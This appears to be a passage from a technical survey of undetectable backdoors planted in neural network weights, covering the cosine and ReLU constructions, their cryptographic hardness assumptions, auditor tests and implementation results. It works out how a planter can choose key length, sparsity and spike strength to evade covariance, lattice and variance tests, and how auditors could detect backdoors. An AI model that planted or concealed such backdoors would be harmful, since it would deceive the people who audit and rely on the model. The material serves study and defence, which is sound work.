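CLWE is a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE), an older problem that underlies much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of ℓ whole numbers modulo q. They publish random lists of the same kind, each with a noisy value of its inner product with the secret, modulo q. The task is to tell these noisy values from random numbers.

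Gupte and colleagues convert LWE samples directly into CLWE samples. They first use an earlier reduction to give the secret a fixed length r. They add Gaussian noise to the coordinates of each published list and divide by q, leaving real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then they replace each number with a random one that has the same fractional part and follows a Gaussian distribution. This changes each coordinate by a whole number, and the secret's entries are also whole numbers, so the inner product modulo 1 stays the same.

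The Gaussian must be wide enough for its fractional part to look uniform in every coordinate of every sample. For N samples in D dimensions, this gives, in the units of their proofs,

γ = r · √(ln N + ln D + a security allowance).

Gupte and colleagues define CLWE with variance 1 in their introduction but use 1/(2π) in their proofs, so the bound for the network's weights is this one divided by √(2π), or about 2.5. The figures below include that conversion.

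The reduction needs no quantum computer. Combined with an earlier result by Brakerski and colleagues, it shows that CLWE in k dimensions is at least as hard as GapSVP in about √k dimensions, even for ordinary computers. An auditor with an ordinary computer could still have no test even if quantum computers could solve all lattice problems. But the loss of dimension is severe, since the hardness guarantee for a key with 10,000 nonzero coordinates would rest on lattice problems in only about 100 dimensions.

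The reduction also covers sparse secrets directly, with no padding. Here the hidden direction has k nonzero coordinates of equal size and random sign, and its positions among the D coordinates contribute to the secrecy. Ignoring smaller terms, Gupte and colleagues require

k · log₂(D/k) ≥ (ℓ + 1) · log₂ q.

The left side is roughly the key's randomness in bits, and the right side is the number of bits an LWE secret with ℓ + 1 numbers would need. A more exact key requires a larger q, which allows fewer unknowns.

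With a million hidden units, D = 10,000, layers of noise 10⁻⁶ and k = 100, the left side is 664 bits. Tracking the noise through each step gives a q of about 4 × 10⁸, or 29 bits, which leaves an LWE problem with about 22 unknowns. The problem has a little over 100 unknowns when k = 1,000 and two when k = 10, while practical lattice encryption uses several hundred. The same figures give a minimum γ of about 2.5√k before the security allowance, so the published key of length 2√k is slightly too short for this proof.

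Because these numbers are so small, the proof offers no practical assurance for keys of this size. They don't give an auditor an attack, though, because an easy LWE problem at the start of the chain doesn't imply that the pancake problem at the end is easy.

The sparse result is more useful for large D. If we assume only that LWE takes more than polynomial time to solve, k can be any fixed small power of D, as in the original theorem. If we assume it takes nearly exponential time, k can be as small as a modest power of log D.

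### What means, variances and moments reveal

An auditor would probably begin with simple statistics. The mean of a planted row is exactly zero because the half-integers are symmetric about zero. The variance along the key direction differs from 1 by a tiny amount.

To see why, let t be the component of a row along the key. When the noise is small, the planted density of t is proportional to the ordinary bell curve multiplied by

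1 − 2cos(2πγt) + 2cos(4πγt) − …

The cosines add up to sharp peaks at the layers. But they oscillate so fast that, in the average of any slowly varying function of t, they almost cancel. For t², the first cosine contributes nearly everything that remains, and the variance comes out above 1 by about

8π²γ² · exp(−2π²γ²).

With γ = 2√10, the exponent is about −790 and the excess is 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁰. The covariance matrix of the weights differs from that of honest weights only by this amount, in the one direction. Since the error in estimating a D-dimensional covariance matrix from m rows is around √(D/m), an auditor who does not exploit sparsity needs about D divided by the square of the excess:

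| Key length γ | Excess variance along the key | Rows needed at D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 500,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.0024 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻³² | 4 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 6.3 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁰ | 10⁶⁸³ |

Higher moments help surprisingly little. Any function of a Gaussian number can be built from Hermite polynomials, which play the part that pure tones play in sound. In the first cosine, the polynomial of even degree r has a squared weight of

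4 · exp(−c²) · c^(2r)/r!, where c = 2πγ.

This is four times the Poisson distribution with mean c². At γ = 2√10 that mean is about 1,580, so most of the detectable signal from the layers is in polynomials of roughly that degree.

Researchers often use low-degree polynomials as a stand-in for fast algorithms in problems of this kind. The auditor computes a polynomial of all the weights and checks whether its value is unusual. The usual proxy for polynomial time is a degree around log D, which is 9 for D = 10,000. Even if the auditor uses degree 100 and knows the secret direction, and so can choose the best polynomial, its averages over planted and honest weights differ by less than 10⁻²⁵⁸ standard deviations in a network with a million hidden units.

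Bruna and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which never access individual rows. Such an algorithm can query the average of any function of a row, however hard to compute, and receives an answer accurate to within some tolerance. Means, covariances, moments and histograms are all averages of this kind. Two pancake distributions with well-separated directions are almost uncorrelated, so a single answer can rule out very few directions. The algorithm has to rule out nearly all of the exponentially many such directions in k dimensions.

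When γ is of order √k and β is an inverse power of k, the number of queries needed is exponential in k, even if the answers are exponentially precise. This result requires no lattice assumption, but it contains an unspecified constant, and at k = 10 the exponential factor is too small for the bound to be meaningful. The moment calculation is more informative at that size.

An earlier pancake distribution, by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, matched the low moments of a Gaussian exactly by spacing the layers unevenly. Bruna and colleagues space the layers evenly, which gives up the exact match but provides the connection to lattices. The backdoor also needs even spacing, because unevenly spaced layers could not all fall on half-integers.

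Neither kind of lower bound covers algorithms that exploit exact arithmetic relations between individual rows. The coin-toss example in the first section had the same weakness, because Gaussian elimination found the hidden rule that simple counts had missed.

### Attacks that succeed

#### A key that is too short

The covariance test takes about exp(γ²) steps, so it runs in less than exponential time whenever γ grows more slowly than √k. According to the table above, the test would detect a key of length 0.5 in a network with a million hidden units, but would fall far short of detecting a key of length 1. Snoogle's key of length 2√k is much longer than needed to defeat covariance estimates alone, because its length comes from the lattice proof, which covers every efficient test.

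#### Layers that are too thin

If the inner products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ of the weight rows gᵢ with the key s are exact half-integers, an auditor can recover the key by lattice reduction. The LLL algorithm finds, in polynomial time, integers c₁, c₂, … that make the combination y = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … extremely short. Since each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is a half-integer, ⟨y, s⟩ is a multiple of ½. But y is so short that ⟨y, s⟩ must also be close to zero, so it is exactly zero and y is perpendicular to the key. Enough such vectors determine the key's direction.

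Noise interferes with the attack because the coefficients multiply it. LLL may return a vector much longer than the shortest one, so the auditor must allow huge coefficients to compensate. In Bruna and colleagues' proof, the number of digits in these coefficients can be proportional to k². The attack therefore works with exponentially small noise but, as far as anyone knows, not with noise of size k⁻⁶ when k is large.

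A related learning problem has the same dividing line. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies learning a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a hidden projection of Gaussian data. With polynomially small noise, any polynomial-time learner would give a quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. With exponentially small noise, an algorithm based on LLL learns certain families of these functions in polynomial time, even if an adversary chooses the noise. This algorithm is neither gradient-based nor a statistical-query algorithm, so lower bounds for those methods do not apply to it.

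Researchers also often treat the failure of sum-of-squares, a powerful family of optimisation algorithms, as a sign that a problem is hard. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) shows that lattice methods can succeed where sum-of-squares fails. Evidence from restricted algorithms is therefore weakest when the data have a hidden arithmetic structure, as the planted weights do. The argument that the weights stay hidden relies mainly on the reduction from lattice problems.

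#### Too few nonzero coordinates

When k is small, lattice reduction works even with ordinary noise. Suppose k = 10, β = 10⁻⁶, and the auditor knows which ten coordinates the key uses. The auditor combines 30 rows using integer coefficients between −10 and 10. There are 21³⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁹, such combinations, so some should have a length of only about 0.01. For such a combination y, the product ⟨y, s⟩ is at most 0.06 in absolute value, so the only multiple of ½ it can be near is zero, and noise moves it from zero by only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In honest weights, the product with any fixed direction of the same length would typically be several hundred times larger. A lattice problem with a few dozen dimensions is easy in practice, so the auditor can find several such combinations and work out the key.

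An auditor who doesn't know the key coordinates has to search for them, and finding them one at a time is hard. Leaving out a coordinate of size a smears the layers and shrinks the first cosine by a factor of exp(−2π²a²), which is 5 × 10⁻³⁵ for a typical coordinate of size 2. Guessing nine out of ten coordinates correctly therefore usually looks no better than guessing none, unless the missing one is small.

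Gupte and colleagues analyse a search for keys whose nonzero coordinates all have the same size. Their algorithm tries every choice of positions and signs and checks whether all the rows fall in the predicted layers. For k = 10, D = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the search needs only 37 rows by their formula, but there are 3 × 10³⁶ keys to try. Goldwasser and colleagues' keys have coordinates of varying size, so an auditor would have to combine a search over positions with the lattice attack.

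With D = 100, there are only 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten positions, and running the small lattice attack on each is a large but feasible computation. In a wider network, the unknown positions make an attack harder, although the padding proof does not count this added difficulty. For any fixed k, the search takes polynomial time as D grows, so k must also grow for the search to take longer than polynomial time.

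### Reliability, key length and concealment

Snoogle wants the key to reverse every prediction, be short, and remain hidden, but these goals conflict. A more reliable reversal needs a smaller β, which raises the approximation factor k/β. Compensating for this requires a larger k, and the key's length grows as 2√k.

Compare two targets for a network with a million hidden units. If Snoogle is content with reversing most predictions, the earlier estimate suggests that β = 0.05 is enough. If the client's training method guarantees only a margin of one millionth and Snoogle wants a reversal on every input that has it, the worst-case bound requires β to be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The table gives the approximation factor for each target, ignoring logarithms, next to the factor that LLL guarantees:

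| k | Key length 2√k | Factor at β = 0.05 | Factor at β = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | LLL's guarantee, 2^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 200 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 32 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 63 | 20,000 | 3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵⁰ |

At k = 10, LLL solves the lattice problem for either target, so the theorem's assumption gives no protection. For LLL not to be guaranteed to reach the required factor, k must be at least 17 for the modest target and 83 for the strict one. The key's minimum length then rises from about 8 to 18. These figures are optimistic for Snoogle, because LLL usually finds much shorter vectors than it guarantees and slower algorithms do even better. A cautious Snoogle would choose a k of many hundreds or more.

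The tension disappears for large enough k, because 2^(k/2) grows faster than any fixed power of k. Snoogle can then set β to any inverse power of k and still rely on the assumption. The theorem can therefore guarantee all three properties at once, with a key that is short compared with √D. But for a particular network with 500 inputs, there may be no value of k that provides them.

### How secure is the lattice assumption?

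The lattice problems behind this theorem are almost certainly not NP-hard at these approximation factors, though people sometimes describe them that way. NP-hardness would make the assumption as safe as P ≠ NP (at least against ordinary computers). But Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that GapSVP with a factor of about √k is in both NP and coNP, meaning that a short, checkable proof exists whether the answer is yes or no. If such a problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. The cosine theorem uses a factor of about k/β, well above √k. The lattice assumption could therefore fail even if P ≠ NP, and confidence in it comes mainly from many failed attempts to break it.

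The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI released in October 2026, does not affect the cosine theorem. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, whereas the theorem only requires lattice problems to take more than polynomial time. Someone could try to use the new algorithm by translating a lattice problem into 3-SAT, but the translation would need far more variables than the lattice has dimensions. If a k-dimensional lattice problem needed k² variables, for example, an algorithm taking 2^(n/log n) steps on n variables would be slower than existing lattice algorithms, which take about 2^(ck) steps for some constant c.

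Quantum attacks on lattices are a more direct threat. Anthropic's attack of November 2026 does not affect the theorem because it only works on module lattices, but an extension to general lattices would remove the theorem's main support. The classical reduction would still support undetectability against auditors with ordinary computers, but only from the hardness of lattice problems in √k dimensions.

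Bruna and colleagues present their reduction both as evidence that CLWE is hard and as a possible way to solve lattice problems, because a fast algorithm for CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Their covariance test is simpler than Arora and Ge's algorithm for LWE and runs about as fast, which they consider an encouraging sign that CLWE is the better target. In 2020, they knew of no algorithm for CLWE that improved on the best lattice algorithms.

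Breaking LWE would not automatically give auditors a test for planted weights. Gupte and colleagues show how to turn an LWE solver into a CLWE solver when the secret direction comes from a discrete set, such as vectors whose nonzero entries all have the same magnitude. Snoogle's key points in a random direction drawn from a continuous distribution within its k coordinates, a case Gupte and colleagues leave open.

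## The ReLU construction and how strong its hidden signal may be

In a cosine network, the planted weights follow an arithmetic rule that involves every active coordinate at once. The ReLU construction has a simpler hidden signal, in which the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction than along any other. Goldwasser and colleagues give this construction in an appendix, where they warn, "We make no effort to optimize this construction, quantitatively or qualitatively." With the parameters the appendix states, an auditor of a large network can recover the key by computing one variance per input coordinate.

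### A network that measures length

The honest algorithm draws m Gaussian rows g₁, …, gₘ and classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign( (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) − τ ).

The threshold τ is the only number it fits to the data. (Goldwasser and colleagues say that a weighted average would also work, as long as the weights are spread over many units.)

For a fixed x, the product ⟨g, x⟩ is a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x‖. If Z is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of max(0, Z) is

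∫₀^∞ z · exp(−z²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π).

So with many hidden units, the network's average is close to ‖x‖/√(2π), or about 0.40 times the length of the input, whatever the input's direction.

An input's direction still affects its score slightly because m is finite. One unit's output has a standard deviation of about 0.58‖x‖, so the average of m units has one of about 0.58‖x‖/√m. The published claim covers inputs of length 1, and in a network with a million hidden units their scores average about 0.399, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006. A threshold that splits these inputs into two classes must lie within that narrow range, and where an input's score falls in the range depends on the random weights, not on the training labels. Goldwasser and colleagues call the procedure a reasonable heuristic for choosing a boundary, or a starting point for further training, but on unit-length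 inputs the scores it separates differ very little.

### The planted weights

Snoogle picks k of the D coordinates at random and builds a unit vector v with entries ±1/√k at those coordinates and 0 elsewhere. To make a planted row, it draws an honest row g and a separate standard Gaussian number z, then computes g + √θ·z·v. The planted row follows the distribution N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. With θ = 0.5 and k = 32, the added term changes each of the k chosen weights by ±0.125z, while the standard deviation of a weight in an honest row is 1.

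For these rows, the variance of ⟨g, x⟩ is ‖x‖² + θ⟨x, v⟩², so the network's average becomes

√(‖x‖² + θ⟨x, v⟩²) / √(2π).

The inner product of a typical unit-length input with v is about 1/√D. The extra term is then about θ/D, so the planted network processes the input as an honest network would. To activate the backdoor, the key holder submits x + λv, which makes the inner product large.

The extra term is a square and can only raise the average, so the backdoor works in only one direction. Subtracting λv works as well as adding it. Adding λv twice raises the average further, whereas adding a cosine key twice restores the original prediction.

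### How much of the effect belongs to the key

If θ = 0.5, λ = 2 and x is a unit-length input orthogonal to v, then the squared length of x + 2v is 1 + 4 = 5. In the planted network, the spike adds 0.5 · 4 = 2 to the variance.

| Input | Honest network | Planted network |
|---|---|---|
| x | √1/√(2π) = 0.40 | √1/√(2π) = 0.40 |
| x + 2v | √5/√(2π) = 0.89 | √7/√(2π) = 1.06 |
| x + 2v, rescaled to length 1 | √1/√(2π) = 0.40 | √1.4/√(2π) = 0.47 |

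Activating the backdoor raises the planted network's average by 0.66, but three quarters of that rise comes from the input's larger norm. An honest network with a threshold near 0.40 would also approve x + 2v. Either network would also approve an applicant who had no key and added 2 to a single coordinate chosen at random. Multiplying x by 3 moves it as far as the key does and gives an average of 1.20, which is higher than the key achieves. The two networks would decide differently on x + 2v only if the threshold τ lay between 0.89 and 1.06, and a network with that threshold rejects every ordinary applicant.

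The proof sketch requires λ > 1/θ and argues that the activated input gives each unit a standard deviation of at least λθ. It doesn't mention that the standard deviation is at least λ even when θ is zero, so the activation step would also succeed on honest weights. The sketch also compares the standard deviation with τ without first dividing it by √(2π), but correcting this doesn't change the condition λ > 1/θ for a threshold near 0.40. Since θ is at most 1, λ must exceed 1, which makes the perturbation longer than the input it perturbs. The construction still meets the formal definition of a backdoor, which requires only that the planted network change its answer, even if an honest network would too.

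Someone who has the weights can raise the network's score more than the key does. The average of the m rows is a vector of length about √(D/m), which is 1 when the network is as wide as its input. In that case, adding twice the unit vector in that direction raises the hidden units' inputs by about 2 on average. The network's score rises to about 2.2, or 1.0 after rescaling, compared with 1.06 and 0.47 for the key. However, this attack changes all D coordinates, while the key changes only k.

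The bank can remove the effect of length by rescaling every application to length 1 before the first layer. Oddly, this makes the construction more convincing as a backdoor. A random sparse vector no longer helps an applicant systematically, but the key still raises the score from 0.40 to 0.47. With a million hidden units, ordinary scores differ by only about 0.0006, so a rise of 0.07 is some 125 times the natural spread. For small θ, the rise is about

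0.2 · θ · λ²/(1 + λ²).

With λ = 2, a θ of only 0.018 produces a rise five times the natural spread. Snoogle could therefore use a much weaker signal than the appendix suggests, and the calculations below show that it would have to do so.

### Two quick tests for the spike

An auditor looking for raised variance in an unknown direction would naturally start with the sample covariance matrix of the m rows. Its largest eigenvalue is the largest sample variance in any direction. For honest weights, the eigenvalues are not all close to 1. Sampling error spreads them out, up to about (1 + √(D/m))², which is 4 when m = D. A spike produces an eigenvalue above this range only if

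θ > √(D/m).

Random-matrix theorists call this the BBP transition. At m = D it requires θ > 1, so the eigenvalue test detects nothing in the range that Goldwasser and colleagues allow.

The test ignores the fact that v is sparse. A simpler one exploits it. The auditor computes the variance of each column of weights, one for each input coordinate. In a planted network, the k active coordinates have variance 1 + θ/k and the others have variance 1. A variance estimated from m Gaussian numbers has a standard error of √(2/m), and the largest of D such errors is about √(2 ln D) standard errors. The highest honest column therefore lies about 2√(ln D/m) above 1, and the active coordinates stand out if

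θ/k > 2√(ln D/m).

### The published parameters at a million dimensions

The appendix takes m of order D, θ of order 1 and k = D^α with α below ½. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try these values on a concrete network. The following figures come from applying the two tests to D = m = 1,000,000, k = 32 and θ = 0.5.

The excess variance in each active coordinate is 0.5/32 = 0.016, and the noise ceiling is 2√(13.8/1,000,000) = 0.007. The excess is about 11 standard errors in the 32 active coordinates and about 5 in the highest of the million honest ones, so the auditor can list the active coordinates after a single pass over the weights. The covariances between pairs of active coordinates are 0.016 or −0.016, with an error of about 0.001. From these the auditor can work out the signs of the key's entries up to an overall flip, which is enough to recover the key because v and −v work equally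 well.

In a smaller network the same choice of θ looks safer. With D = m = 10,000 and k = 10, the excess is 0.05 and the ceiling 0.06, so the largest variance alone gives nothing away. But a cryptographic guarantee should get stronger as the problem grows, and this one gets weaker. If k = D^α and m = D, the excess divided by the ceiling is

θ · D^(½−α) / (2√(ln D)),

which grows without limit for any fixed θ and any α below ½. Read with a constant θ, then, the claim is false. It can be true if θ shrinks as D grows, which the notation θ = O(1) permits, but in that case the condition λ > 1/θ requires an ever longer perturbation.

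Snoogle can best hide the spike from this test by giving v equal entries of ±1/√k. If the entries were unequal, the largest would stand out first.

### Keeping the spike hidden, and the limit on width

For the million-dimensional network with k = 32, the active coordinates fall below the noise ceiling when θ is less than 0.24, but a value just under 0.24 isn't enough to hide them. At θ = 0.2, about half of the 32 active coordinates lie more than 4.4 standard errors above 1, where an honest network would have only about five coordinates out of a million. An auditor who counts the high columns instead of checking only the highest would notice the surplus. At θ = 0.05, the active coordinates average only about one standard error above 1, and counting no longer helps much.

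The published rule requires λ above 20 when θ = 0.05. The activated input is then about 20 times as long as the original, and the spike adds almost nothing to the average, which is 7.99 in an honest network and 8.19 in the planted one. If the bank rescales its inputs, the same θ with λ = 2 raises the score by 0.008, about 14 times the natural spread. So the backdoor can work with a small θ, but only if the inputs are rescaled, a case the appendix doesn't consider.

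Every hidden unit is another sample from the same spiked distribution, so a wider network gives the auditor more evidence. This table keeps D = 1,000,000 and k = 32 and changes only the width:

| Hidden units m | Eigenvalue test works for θ above | Column variances work for θ above | λ required by the published rule at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
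| 10,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.075 | 13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 42 |

Equivalently, for a given θ, the column test succeeds once the width m exceeds 4k² ln D/θ², which is about 226,000 hidden units for θ = 0.5 and k = 32. The network in the example was more than four times that wide. The cosine construction has no comparable limit on width, because its theorem covers every polynomial width.

Snoogle doesn't necessarily control the width, since the client may specify it. It also can't safely reuse a key, because if ten banks buy networks with the same v and pool their weights, they have ten times as many rows, and the limits for θ fall by a factor of about three.

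A larger k lowers the excess in each column, but the key then changes more coordinates. The eigenvalue test also still limits θ to √(D/m), because it doesn't depend on k. The published range of θ is plausible only where k is close to √D, and even there the changes to the input are conspicuous. With k = 1,000 and λ = 2, each coordinate the key changes moves by 0.063, about 60 times the typical coordinate size of 0.001 in a unit-length input with a million dimensions.

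*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which later used sparse PCA for networks with several layers, builds the limit on samples into its assumption. The assumption requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log D/m), with one sample per modified neuron. Up to constants, the column test starts to work when θ reaches that bound.

### What the reductions from planted clique establish

Another efficient test might still find a spike that two simple tests miss. The evidence that no efficient test can find it comes from reductions, which turn a graph that may contain a planted clique into a set of samples that may contain a spike. A fast test for the spike could then be used to detect the clique quickly.

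Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, gave the original reduction to a testing problem of this kind. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013) points out that both hypotheses in Berthet and Rigollet's version are whole families of distributions, and that the data need not be Gaussian. Their result therefore rules out efficient tests that work across a whole family, but not a test that works only for Gaussians. An auditor of a random-feature network could use such a test, because the auditor knows that honest weights are exactly Gaussian.

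*Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) closed most of this gap by producing Gaussian samples with a spiked covariance. One of its reductions works as follows.

1. Write the graph as a square table with a 1 for each edge and a 0 for each missing edge. Replace each entry by a random real number, using one distribution for edges and another for non-edges. The two distributions are chosen so that an even mixture of them is a standard Gaussian, while entries that are certain to be edges get a slightly raised mean. The table is now Gaussian noise, plus a faint raised block if there is a clique.
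2. Apply a random rotation that mixes the columns. Gaussian noise looks the same after a rotation. The block turns into a random multiple of one fixed vector, the list of clique members, added to every column. Each column is now a sample with extra variance along that vector.
3. Keep each row of the table with a certain probability, place the kept rows at random positions, and fill all other positions with fresh noise. This thins out the secret vector to the desired number of nonzero entries.

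The columns of the final table can serve as the weight rows of a ReLU network. A purely random graph yields honest weights, and a graph with a clique yields planted ones, up to a small error. (The number of nonzero entries and the strength of the spike vary slightly from run to run, so the problem is a close variant of the original.)

In the notation of the network, the result requires D ≥ m, k much smaller than √m, and

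θ much smaller than k/√(m log m).

This confirms the calculation above. The permitted θ falls as the network gets wider. At m = D, it is of order 1, up to a logarithmic factor, only when k is close to √D. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Brennan and Bresler for a lemma that allows θ = O(1) for every k up to √D, which is more than the theorem gives.

The next table compares this limit with others at D = m = 1,000,000, leaving out unknown constants. The second column gives the weakest spike that an auditor with unlimited time could detect by searching every set of k coordinates. The last column gives the weaker of the two spikes that the quick tests can find.

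| k | Unlimited time, √(k ln D/m) | Brennan and Bresler's limit, k/√(m ln m) | Quick tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 1 |

At k = 32 the theorem adds nothing, because the spikes it covers are too weak for anyone to detect reliably. It begins to matter when k exceeds (ln D)², here about 190. More elaborate algorithms may succeed when θ lies between the theorem's limit and the range of the quick tests. Brennan and Bresler describe a polynomial-time method, based on semidefinite programming, that works for θ down to roughly k/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 0.032 for k = 32 and 0.5 for k = 500. A careful Snoogle would also keep θ below those values.

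A separate theorem in the same paper covers networks wider than their input. It also needs a weaker assumption, that cliques smaller than n^α are hard to find for some positive α, so it could hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for cliques well below √n. Under this assumption, sparse PCA is hard right up to the point where the best known algorithms succeed, provided that k is at most about m^(α/3). With α close to ½ and a million hidden units, this bound is only about 10, so the theorem applies to very sparse keys in very wide networks.

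### How secure is planted clique?

The largest clique in a random graph on n vertices has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or about 40 when n = 1,000,000. A planted clique of 50 vertices would be larger than any of these, and an exhaustive search over small groups of vertices would find it in n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Every known polynomial-time algorithm needs a planted clique with on the order of √n vertices, which is 1,000 here.

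The figure comes from counting neighbours. Each vertex has about n/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Joining a vertex to a clique of size c gives it about c/2 extra neighbours. When c is much smaller than √n, this increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the count.

Better algorithms have lowered the constant in front of √n but not the exponent of n. A message-passing algorithm from 2015 finds cliques of about 0.61√n vertices in nearly the time it takes to read the graph. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, find cliques of 0.33√n vertices in about the time of one matrix multiplication, by estimating weighted counts of small subgraphs. Slower versions find smaller cliques, and each further halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by roughly n. A polynomial-time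 algorithm therefore exists for any fixed fraction of √n, but none is known for cliques of size n^0.49.

*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds a public-key encryption scheme that relies partly on this hardness. It cites a result by Hirahara and Shimizu that detecting a planted clique is as hard as finding it. Any method an auditor could use to detect a planted clique could therefore be turned into an algorithm that finds it.

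The planted clique assumption is weaker support for undetectability than the worst-case lattice problems behind the cosine network. It concerns random graphs, so an efficient algorithm that works on typical instances would refute it. Exhaustive search also takes only about n^(log n) steps, so the assumption cannot guarantee that a test for the backdoor needs exponential time.

### The advantage is small, not negligible

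White-box undetectability requires that no efficient test have more than a negligible advantage. Planted clique doesn't meet this requirement, because an auditor can count the graph's edges. With n = 10,000 and a clique of 50, the planted graph has about 600 more edges than expected, and the standard deviation is about 3,500. Guessing "planted" whenever the count is above its midpoint gives an advantage of about 7 percentage points.

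Researchers who study the problem therefore state the conjecture in a form that allows efficient tests a larger advantage. Ghosal and colleagues assume only that no efficient test has an advantage above one third. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that planted clique lies outside BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a bounded error rate. Neither assumption rules out a test that is right slightly more often than chance.

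The same kind of test applies to the network. Add up the squares of all mD first-layer weights. For honest weights the total is about mD with a standard deviation of √(2mD), and the spike adds mθ. In standard deviations, the shift is

θ · √(m/(2D)).

At m = D and θ = 0.5, this is 0.35, which gives an advantage of 14 percentage points without searching for the key. At θ = 0.05, the advantage is 1.4 points. The advantage doesn't depend on k, so spreading the key over more coordinates doesn't change it.

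Snoogle can shrink the advantage by reducing θ, but can't make it negligible without making the backdoor useless. For the rescaled version to move scores by more than their natural spread, θ must be at least a few times 1/√m, and the advantage of the sum-of-squares test is then at least of order 1/√D. An inverse power of D is not negligible, so the ReLU construction can be undetectable only in the weaker sense that the advantage tends to zero. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* states its sparse PCA assumption in this weaker form.

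A regulator who collected networks from many banks could still exploit an advantage of 1.4 points. With θ = 0.05 and m = D, the combined totals from about 7,000 networks would differ by three standard deviations from the value expected for honest networks, even if Snoogle used a fresh key for each.

### Can low-degree predictions be trusted?

Besides the reductions, the evidence that planted clique is hard comes from proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail when the clique size is below √n. Kunisky and Mao list local search by the Metropolis process, statistical-query algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares. They note that the sum-of-squares bound only covers clique sizes up to slightly below √n. Two recent results bear on how well the failure of low-degree polynomials predicts that every efficient algorithm will fail.

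Samuel Hopkins turned the prediction into a precise conjecture in 2018. Suppose a planted distribution treats all vertices alike, and polynomials of degree slightly above log n can't tell it from uniform random bits. Hopkins conjectured that if someone then replaces a fixed fraction of the planted data with fresh random bits, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the result from uniform random bits. The added noise is meant to spoil methods such as Gaussian elimination.

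*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the conjecture for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time. It also gave a polynomial-time counterexample for rectangular tables of data, but that counterexample lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires. A network's first layer is also a rectangular table, and researchers have used the low-degree method to predict hardness for spiked covariance models, which have the same shape.

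A year later, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time conjecture by constructing random graphs in which every small set of edges is exactly uniform, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. Each vertex has a secret list of bits, and a fixed algebraic formula decides from two lists whether their vertices are joined. To detect this structure, Mao's test picks a few reference vertices and about √n others. It records which reference vertices each of the others is joined to, extends each record with products of its entries, and checks whether the extended records are linearly independent. They almost always are in a purely random graph, but in the planted graph the formula forces some to depend on others. Enough of these dependencies survive for the test to work even when a small fraction of the edges is replaced. The test takes time proportional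 to the size of the graph, and a version of the example works for Gaussian data.

Neither paper gives a faster way to find a planted clique or a sparse spike. Both counterexamples were built around an algebraic code, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude that kind of structure. Neither a planted clique nor a spiked Gaussian has it; the Gaussian's rows are independent and differ from honest rows only in their covariance. The low-degree bounds for these problems still hold for polynomials, but the general principle that would have extended them to every efficient test can no longer be relied on. The ReLU network's secrecy therefore depends more heavily on the reduction from planted clique, and on the fact that, after long effort, no one has found an efficient algorithm for finding planted cliques much smaller than √n.

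## What implementations have measured

The proofs describe what happens as networks grow without limit, so they leave open whether the key works in a network of modest size built with ordinary software. Two projects have tried it. Van Harskamp built both the cosine and the ReLU network for a 2025 master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*. Collins and colleagues, at Old Dominion University and a laboratory of the US National Security Agency, built only the cosine network but tested it much more thoroughly. There seems to be no later implementation of the cosine network.

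### A circle in two dimensions

Van Harskamp gave both networks the same task, which was to decide whether a point in the plane lies inside or outside a circle. The accuracies are averages over ten runs with 2,000 inputs:

| Network and inputs | Cosine | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Planted network | 99.31% | 52.83% |
| Planted network, activated inputs | 6.62% | 45.30% |
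| Planted network, random noise added to inputs | 50.19% | 43.38% |

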